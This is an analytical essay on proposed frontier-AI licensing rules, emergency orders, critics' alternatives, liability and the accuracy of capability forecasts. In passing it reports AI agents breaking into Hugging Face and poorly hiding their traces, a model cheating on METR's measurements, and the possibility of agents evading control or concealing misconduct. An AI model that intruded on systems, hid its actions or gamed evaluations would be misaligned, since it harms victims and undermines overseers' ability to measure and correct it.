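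The bill requires licenses for the examiners, called independent verification organizations, rather than for the models. An organization would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The Under Secretary would license it only after finding every part of the plan adequate. It could lose the license if a model it had verified fell short of the bill's safety standard, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. It would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

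Suppose a very large company trains a bigger Heron with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Its verification organization would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommended corrections. The bill doesn't require the company to adopt them, but the Under Secretary's regulations would specify when corrective action is mandatory.

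The bill allows these assessments to happen before a release but doesn't guarantee it for every model. The organization must report at least every six months, so if it reported in March and the bigger Heron went on sale in May, the next regular report might not arrive until September. If the organization concluded that new abilities had invalidated an earlier finding, it would have to file an extra report within seven days, and the Under Secretary could order an assessment at any time. OpenAI's blueprint is stricter about assessment before release.

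The organization would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the expected harm from a catastrophe. If the bigger Heron would bring $4 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the chance of catastrophe would have to stay below 0.4 percent. A model with $20 billion in benefits could carry a risk of up to 2 percent. This standard allows a useful model to be more dangerous than a trivial one. But since nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably, two competent organizations could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

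The bill defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The 600 smaller attacks in the earlier example would not count, because none would exceed either threshold on its own.

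### The emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would still let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency. The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. The order could be limited to some customers or uses, and it would normally extend to altered copies of the model and to later models trained largely on its answers.

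If the Secretary acted against the bigger Heron on 1 May, the order would at first be provisional, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger left no time. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, which the Secretary would have to hold and decide within 30 days of the request. The government would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order would expire within 45 days. To keep Heron off the market beyond mid-June, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

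The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. But no court could review a provisional order before a final one existed, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore delay a release by up to 45 days, then let the order lapse without having to defend it in court. A second provisional order would need materially different facts, and Congress would receive notice of each order within three days. Anthropic's draft bill is more protective here because, as Baker Botts explains, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model.

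The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction imposed for that reason would be unenforceable. This would make it harder for officials to use export controls as they did against Anthropic in June 2026, though they might avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as access by foreign nationals.

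### The November rewrite

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would be "federalized". But large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. If the state laws lapsed on enactment, this delay would create the gap that Khan warned of.

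States would also lose the chance to try stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have required public safety plans and incident reports from developers above the same 10^26 threshold. The bill failed this year after the White House opposed it, and the federal bill would stop Utah from passing its core provisions later, though rules to protect minors might still be allowed.

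After the midterm elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill. The version she summarized on 19 November would set a federal minimum, overriding only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits related to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. In September he had hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the new text had not yet appeared. It also reported that Rep. Lieu was drafting his own rules on testing, audits and disclosure, and that he would reject a bill that limits states to the federal standard.

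### When a test finds danger

Disclosure alone does not stop a dangerous release. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could warn that a model might help somebody start an epidemic, and the developer could publish the warning and sell the model anyway. Khan considers this the weakest point of the design, because a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has a similar worry about outside testing in general. She said in September that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

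Supporters of the middle position can reply that a warning gives other people reasons and time to act. Hospitals could refuse to buy from the company, insurers could raise its premiums, and victims could later use the ignored warning as evidence of negligence. If testers discovered that Heron could break into a common operating system, the operating system's maker could start repairing the flaw before Heron went on sale. This reply works fairly well for hacking, where defenders can often limit the damage, but poorly for a biological weapon, because other customers' refusal to buy the model wouldn't stop one determined buyer from using it.

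The FRONTIER Act's emergency order is meant for such cases. OpenAI supports the bill, even though its own blueprint would give CAISI no power to block releases. Anyone who accepts the order accepts a veto in rare circumstances, so they now disagree with supporters of licensing only about who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear.

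## The case against approval before release

People who oppose approval before release disagree about how dangerous AI is. In September 2026, President Trump called the industry's safety warnings a "hoax", according to the Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*. Someone who believes that has no reason to want licensing, although Trump's own administration has controlled releases since June. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) takes a milder view. Its writers have spent years disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, and they see little evidence that the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted of their own volition. They accept that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with AI, but want to examine each step toward a supposed catastrophe before choosing a remedy. Good evidence of how releasing a model would lead to mass harm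 should therefore matter to them.

The best-known critics accept that AI could be very dangerous but doubt that licensing would help. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, an AI teaching and research group, replied at length to Anderljung and colleagues' white paper in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He considers two futures. If AI's abilities level off, licensing would at worst be unnecessary and let companies influence their regulators, which he thinks society could live with. His objections concern the other future, in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history.

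Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call AI a "normal technology". In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compares AI to electricity and expects it to transform the world over decades, so by "normal" they don't mean mundane. To support requiring approval before release, critics like these would need evidence that refusing releases makes people safer, as well as proof that AI is dangerous.

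### Rules for uses instead of models

Howard describes a model as a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers. It can do harm only once somebody connects it to a system or acts on its answers. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can guarantee all of them are safe. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that people can't misuse to building a computer that people can't use for bad things.

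Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) argues that drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly, partly because the product is not clearly defined. A trial can test one dose of a drug against one illness, but Heron's effects depend on what a customer asks it to do and which other software it can control. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that turning a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a test involves value judgments and may sometimes be technically impossible. It favors reports of harmful incidents and audits under government oversight.

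Howard would regulate applications of AI, and he accepts some approval in advance if it applies to a use and not to the model. Anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks and audits first. A hospital that let Heron change its network settings might have to pass such an audit. The developer could sell Heron without approval, and a criminal who used it to break in would be prosecuted. Howard would also secure chemical laboratories, machines that print DNA, and other points where AI could help someone do physical harm.

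The criminal would ignore such a rule, though the hospital would obey it. The developer may be the only party able to stop him before an attack, by refusing to sell to him. A licensing authority also doesn't have to certify Heron for every purpose. A license that limits sales to vetted security firms is in effect a rule about uses, which the developer enforces when it sells the model. Howard's objection is much stronger for open-weight models, because the developer cannot restrict how people use them after release.

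He also argues that developing a model cannot itself be harmful, since a model does nothing until someone uses it. The July 2026 breach makes this hard to maintain as a guide to policy. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion that began in OpenAI's internal testing. If a test counts as a use, rules on use have to cover what developers do in their own laboratories. A license for release would not have covered the breach either.

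The case for regulating uses would be weaker if tests of a model reliably predicted how much harm it would do across very different settings, and stronger if the harm depended mostly on the precautions customers take.

### Who would control the most capable models

Howard's main worry is that requiring approval would concentrate power. Employees of the approved companies would have the complete model and could retrain it, study its parameters and use it to build a better one. Everybody else would have only a restricted service, so the employees' lead would grow. A newcomer would need permission before building anything as good as the best existing model, and the board that granted permission might become the most powerful group in the world. Excluded companies and governments would then try to steal the models or place their own people inside the organizations that controlled them. Lazar,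 Howard and Narayanan had already argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it.

Events in 2026 strengthened this worry. In *AI #175*, thezvi, a blogger who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously and often supports regulation, complained that the government had set a precedent for ordering models taken down on 90 minutes' notice because of a misunderstanding. The post also said that OpenAI was waiting for a verdict on GPT-5.6 while talking about giving away 5 percent of itself as "tribute".

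People across the political spectrum also share this worry. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir who has invested in Anthropic, warned in September that safety rules could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). From the left, Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) warns that a few companies will both define the dangers and write the rules. Altman, who asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, now criticizes people who would trade a lot of liberty for safety, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* (2026).

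However, companies that keep their models' parameters secret already have this advantage, and the cost of training keeps many challengers out. A license for release would add to the concentration mainly through compliance costs and by blocking some open-weight models. It would also give a public authority some control over decisions that company executives now make alone. Howard's argument is stronger against a license for training, because officials could then decide who may compete at all. Exemptions for smaller firms and appeals to a court would reduce the danger, but somebody would still have to stop officials from abusing their power.

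Howard would rather make powerful models widely available, so that security experts and biologists everywhere can study the dangers and prepare defenses. He also wants developers to disclose how they built their models, and governments to hire people who understand AI. Others also favor openness. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) feared in June that the action against Anthropic would lead to restrictions on open models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, called for wider use of models that customers can download and modify. Truthout reports that more than 270 had signed their letter by 3 August. Truthout doubts that such openness would do much to reduce corporate power, since the signatories want to embed AI more deeply in the economy and the same few companies would still own the most powerful systems.

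Howard's alternative assumes that most people are not malicious and will use AI to protect one another. This may well be true, but wide access, like a published warning, would help more against hacking than against a biological weapon. thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that legislators have to choose, because a law that lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the government finds, cannot also prevent catastrophic misuse of those models.

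Serious attacks that defenders could not stop, even with access to the same model, would count heavily against Howard's position. His advice not to hurry also depended on there being time, and he cited a 2023 estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 was below 1 percent. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic doesn't refute that estimate, but it makes the estimate a riskier basis for waiting. Howard does not appear to have revised his argument since the incidents of summer 2026.

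### Restriction or resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor share Howard's worry about concentration, but they have focused more on arguing that restrictions fail. Their essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) points out that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law, so the government would have to monitor data centers for unlicensed training. Monitoring gets harder as training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold. At the same rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later, and far more people could afford one. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

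In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, as an alternative to restriction. Restriction can fail all at once if somebody leaks a model's parameters. It also leaves many users dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one affects everyone who uses it, much as worms spread among Windows computers in the 2000s. Resilience relies on many separate defenses, so the others keep working if one fails. They suggest giving software developers AI tools to find flaws in their own software, protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers, and building early-warning systems.

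Some critics also object to licensing on principle, arguing that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They include estimates of AI catastrophe among these beliefs, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from. Supporters of licensing answer that the threat of irreversible harm justifies acting on uncertain evidence.

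In May 2026, after Mythos Preview had shown how well a model could find security flaws, Kapoor and Narayanan defended their view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They pointed out that automated tools had for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders could often use them better because they had better access to their own systems. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate on what happens after someone gets information from a model. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

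In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept a limited form of testing before release. They think that voluntary evaluations, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. But they now expect restrictions to delay the spread of a capability by a few months, rather than the few years they mentioned in 2023.

A delay of a few months can still help if defenders use the time. Suppose Heron can find 1,000 serious flaws in hospital software, and an open-weight model with the same ability will appear six months later. Officials delay Heron's general release but let the software's suppliers use it immediately. If the suppliers repair 150 flaws a month, 100 will remain when the open model appears. If they repair 20 a month, 880 will remain and the delay will have achieved little. On these invented figures, a short delay and money for repairs work much better together than either does alone.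 Refusing release indefinitely would add nothing after the sixth month, because attackers could then use the open model.

The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for giving defenders wide access to AI models. The company used AI to help detect the intrusion and AI agents to reconstruct what had happened. *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that safety restrictions on American models hampered the company's defense and that it turned to a Chinese open model. However, no license had required those restrictions, and a licensing authority could insist on exceptions for defenders. The attackers also included a model that OpenAI had not released, so access to every model on the market did not put the defenders on equal terms.

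Critics often claim both that licensing cannot stop capabilities from spreading and that it would leave them in the hands of a few companies. Both claims can be true, despite the apparent contradiction, if start-ups and universities obey the law while criminals and foreign governments ignore it. But anyone who makes both claims has to explain whom licensing would hold back and whom it would not.

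A greater difficulty is that resilience requires a government that can pass laws, provide money and coordinate many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this and that its efforts so far have been underwhelming. They take this as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking, but a supporter of licensing may prefer not to depend on it. If the government fails to carry out a resilience policy, hospitals with outdated software will remain vulnerable, even if resilience was the better policy. A licensing agency would also need competent officials, but fewer institutions would have to act at once.

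### How the summer changed the resilience argument

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised parts of their position in September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admit that they paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. In 2025 they wrote that better tools for finding flaws tend to favor defenders. They now think it plausible that AI agents will upset that balance, and they call for urgent action.

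Their proposals put more responsibility on developers than their earlier work did. They want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They also call for investment in AI control, the restriction and monitoring of agents so that they cannot do much damage even if they misbehave. They think standards for how AI companies are run could help slow progress at the frontier. None of these proposals requires the government to approve each release.

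They still believe that dangerous behavior will become visible before it does severe harm. They think this year's incidents fit this belief, because the agents hid their traces poorly and the public reacted strongly to fairly small harms. An incident that caused many deaths without such warnings, or the discovery that agents had concealed serious misconduct for a long time, would count against it. The 2025 essay also concedes that some of its proposals, such as promoting open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so it advises governments to be ready to change course. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, argues that people need to acknowledge now how different superintelligent AI could be.

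### Courts and insurers

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also accepts the danger that Mythos Preview revealed. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), he regards a model as an information product, closer to a book than to a drug. American law punishes defamation and fraud after publication but does not normally make writers seek permission first. One exception is that former national security officials must submit their books for review, which has led to years of disputes over delays.

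Castro expects approval to become political. He argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have gone differently if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases. He would give CAISI more money to test models in cooperation with companies and repair the insecure software that makes hacking easy.

The comparison with speech works better as a warning than as a legal argument. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may protect some model algorithms or outputs but does not rule out licensing. The government would still need to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because the Constitution guarantees a fair procedure before the government takes such an interest away. The comparison is also limited because an AI agent, unlike a book, can break into a computer by itself.

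Insurance could give developers a reason to act on the threat of lawsuits before anyone is hurt. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares it to car insurance, where careful drivers may pay lower premiums. Suppose an insurer charges Heron's developer $60 million a year, but only $20 million if it verifies customers' identities. If the checks cost $15 million, the developer saves $25 million by introducing them, and no official has to decide whether Heron is safe. The law could also require insurance, so that victims of smaller accidents would receive at least some compensation.

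But the insurer has to estimate future harm to set the premium. It could price the risk of customer data theft fairly well after a few years of claims. It would have to guess at the risk of an epidemic, much as a licensing board would, and the damage could exceed any payout, as Common Dreams argues.

Supporters of liability disagree about who should pay. Howard would generally hold the person who misuses a tool responsible, and its maker only in cases such as negligence. That works reasonably well when a criminal gives Heron instructions, but less well when an agent breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack. Kapoor and Narayanan want the developer to be liable in such cases. A federal appeals court touched on the problem in August 2026. Techdirt reports that under the court's ruling a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" that the federal hacking law forbids, although it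 can be difficult to say which person.

Victims may struggle even when the law is clear. Tschider, in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, explains that contracts can limit a developer's liability and that a chain of companies between the developer and the victim can obscure where the fault arose. Victims also need to know that an AI system was involved. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) cites recent assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such incidents.

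Castro wrote before the summer's incidents, and the lawsuits and insurance claims that follow such incidents will test his approach. If victims recover their losses and developers tighten their security as a result, legislators will have less need to require a license to guard against ordinary hacking. It will be much harder to argue that existing law gives developers enough reason to be careful if they keep causing losses that nobody can trace or recover.

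## How accurate capability forecasts have been

To prepare for Heron, a licensing authority would need a forecast of hacking capabilities that was accurate to within a few months and had a well-calibrated range of error. If forecasters are 90 percent confident in a range, the outcome should fall inside it about nine times in ten. Published forecasts have rarely met all of these conditions, and they have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

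### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, described tasks on which small models did little better than chance while larger ones did well. If hacking skill appeared in this way, tests of small versions of Heron would give no warning. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, replied that the apparent jumps depended heavily on how researchers graded the answers, since a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer hides partial progress.

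A ten-step version of the earlier 20-step attack shows the difference for five successive models that improve at a steady pace:

| Model | Steps it gets right | Ten-step tasks it completes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 34.9% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, model A would probably complete none. Researchers who counted only completed tasks would see almost no improvement until model D, while those who graded each step would see the same gain from each model to the next.

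Schaeffer and colleagues' argument gives forecasters a good reason to grade each step of a task. It is less reassuring to a regulator, because an attack harms a hospital only if it is completed. Small errors in forecasting each step also produce larger errors in forecasting the whole task. If an agency expects a model to get 80 percent of steps right and the true figure is 85 percent, the model will complete about 20 percent of ten-step tasks instead of 11 percent, assuming errors at each step are independent.

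Choosing measures more carefully has not ended the dispute either. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of research on predicting large models from small ones, concludes that doing so makes some of the irregular results smoother but does not eliminate them.

### Extrapolating from small models

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 language tasks to see how often scores improved smoothly as the models' loss fell. Scores did so on only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to extrapolate, or followed no trend.

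The same task could also show different trends in different laboratories' studies. Lourie and colleagues give three examples from ten tasks that appeared in two studies. On a test of common-sense questions, one study found a clean upward trend, while the other found scores that rose and fell. The studies differed in details such as the number of answers offered for each question. On another test, one study found no trend because its models were too similar to reveal it.

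These results come from two research projects on ordinary language tasks, so they do not show that 61 percent of hacking skills are unpredictable. Lourie and colleagues also expect that better methods may overcome some of the problems. But a regulator could not assume that a smooth trend on one hacking test would appear on another.

Heron's developer would be better placed than outsiders to forecast the model's abilities, but it also has the most to gain from a convenient forecast. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, a model's loss corresponds well to its abilities as long as the training data stay the same. The developer can train small versions of Heron on Heron's own data, whereas an agency that compares models from several companies cannot hold the data fixed.

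### Predicting the scores of agents

Hacking a network requires an agent, a model that can use tools and act repeatedly on the results. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting how well the best models would do. They first tested each method on past data by fitting it to the older of 38 models, predicting the newer models' scores on six general tests and measuring the error.

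The most accurate method used a model's release date to predict a summary of its general ability, and used that summary to predict the test score. Its typical error (root mean square) was about 8 percentage points. Using training compute instead of the release date raised the error to 10.5 points, which is a drawback for most of the bills, since they rely on compute. However, some of the periods in the experiment lasted only two months, and an agency would want to know the error after a year.

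Pimpale and colleagues then forecast results on three tests of agents. They used models' release dates and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, because companies had largely stopped publishing the compute behind their best models. They forecast results both for agents with a simple set of tools and for agents with the best published setup.

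| Test | Forecast for January 2026, simple setup | Forecast for January 2026, best setup | Expected date of a high score | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0, the expert level, in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

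The dates for the first two tests assume the best setup. With the simple setup, the forecast date for 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified was January 2028, almost two years later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems with the simple tools and 62 percent with the best published ones. A statute that specified only "90 percent on SWE-bench Verified" would leave officials and developers arguing about how much effort testers had to put into the setup.

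In November 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of the time. That was six points below the best-setup forecast for January, a respectable result for a prediction made almost a year ahead. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, was further off. According to tdko, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, it implied 85 percent by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75 percent.

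The interval for RE-Bench spans almost eight years, which is too wide for an agency to schedule anything by. That width may well be justified, since Pimpale and colleagues had scores for only eight frontier models. They also warned that their data came mostly from models whose progress depended on more training. Newer models were starting to gain a lot from extra computing during use, so the forecasts might underestimate progress.

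### Forecasting rare behavior

Some forecasts concern a model that exists but that few people have used. Testers might ask Heron 1,000 dangerous questions before release and get 1,000 refusals, but customers will send it many millions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate how a model will behave across that many requests.

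Their method does not just record whether the model refuses. For each question, it estimates the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, which may be tiny but is seldom zero. The riskiest questions matter most, and the probabilities for these rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows. In symbols, for the riskiest question among n:

−log(probability of a harmful answer) = C / n^k

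The testers fit C and k to the ten riskiest questions in their sample. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts (10^−6), and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest of 10,000 will produce a harmful answer about 0.2 percent of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

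Jones and colleagues tested forecasting on Claude models, with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72 percent across all sample sizes. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous here than ones that are too high, because they falsely reassure developers.

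A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 percent could mean anything from 0.1 to 10 percent. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the probability of all harmful answers. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the riskiest question would succeed in more than half of attempts.

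The method assumes that customers will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did. Criminals will change their questions when the first ones fail, a case Jones and colleagues did not test. The method could still help an agency decide whether Heron would keep refusing in June as it had in April, but the agency could not use it in January to predict how capable Heron would be.

### Trends that changed

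The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing AI models, has the most relevant record for Heron because it tracks hacking directly. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied.

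AISI put the 80 percent horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. The horizon would have to double about 4.9 times to reach eight hours, which would take roughly 39 months (until the end of 2028) with the November estimate and 23 months (until August 2027) with the February estimate. Yet by May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish a horizon, but an agency that had planned its tests around either date would have been more than a year late.

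AISI had said that its curve was not a prediction. It had also checked whether any single model was distorting the February estimate, and found that leaving one out changed the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range was accurate about the past but did not allow for a change in the trend. Many error ranges in this field have the same weakness, because they measure how well a curve fits old data, but people treat them as limits on what will happen next.

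Test designers can be surprised too. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had done so in every run they completed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the test "was solved the first time we used it."

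Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic, measured by test scores, had risen to 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, thezvi reports. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about METR's January figures, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The Anthropic figures so far suggest the opposite, although they use a different measure and cover only one company.

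thezvi notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting acceleration. That argument fails once the chart includes models that Anthropic had built but not released. A regulator with access to unreleased models would therefore have noticed the acceleration earlier than a forecaster who relied on public data.

Panels of forecasters have not reliably predicted AI capabilities better than extrapolated trend curves. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records on other subjects gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One unlikely event does not prove that a forecaster was wrong, but the participants also underestimated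 scores on other AI tests.

On Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers, the expected date of "weakly general AI" fell from around the 2040s in the question's early years to the later 2020s. A revision that large suggests the early forecasts were much too late, although nobody can score them while the question is open. The question also requires a single system to pass several unrelated tests, including playing an old video game. Models could get much better at hacking while still failing the game, so the question is a poor guide for an agency worried about Heron.

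### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Checking a forecast requires measuring what models can do, which has become harder as they have improved. METR put the 50 percent time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but its 95 percent interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. METR researcher David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." At a doubling time of 131 days, going from 5 to 66 hours would take 16 months.

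The next measurement was little better. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In June, METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, a problem Metavert connects with the model's cheating. The 40-hour trigger from the earlier example falls within the intervals for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

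AISI ran into the same ceiling with its hacking tasks. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. With it, the results understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do. METR's November update uses longer tasks, which raise the ceiling again, though its title says that abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

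The slope of METR's time horizon trend has held up better than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a consistent error as large as the normal difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. That would move the date in the earlier forecast of a 40-hour model by about five months in either direction, even if the doubling time of 131 days were exactly right. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

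This matters more for a legal trigger than for planning, because a law that applies at 40 hours depends on the level, while an agency can decide how often to test from the slope alone.

Revising a test can also change the measured trend. When METR revised its tasks in January, it recalculated the values for 14 models, and it reports that the new values generally fell within the old margins of error. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that had both values and found steeper growth on the new version. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so an eightfold improvement became roughly twelvefold. The estimate is imprecise because it uses only seven models, and its 95 percent interval runs from almost no difference to 1.39 doublings.

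Costa also examined whether public evidence can connect training compute with ability. Of 62 important models, only seven had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. None of the 35 open-weight models had a horizon, and none of the 2026 models with secret parameters had a compute estimate. METR alone supplied 73 percent of the measurements. The sample is one researcher's selection, but it exposes a gap in the case for compute thresholds. Legislators want to use compute as a sign of danger, but outsiders can barely check whether it is one for recent models. A law that required developers to report their compute and gave testers access to both open and closed models would fill much of this gap before anyone had to rely on a forecast.

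### From a test score to harm

Officials could have a perfect forecast of Heron's score and still not know how much damage the model would do. Suppose Heron will break into 5 percent of hospital networks in a test. A criminal who used it against 100 hospitals could expect to get into five, so serious harm could begin long before the model reached a 50 percent threshold. If the hospitals repaired their software first, a model that scored 50 percent in the test might succeed at only one hospital in 100.

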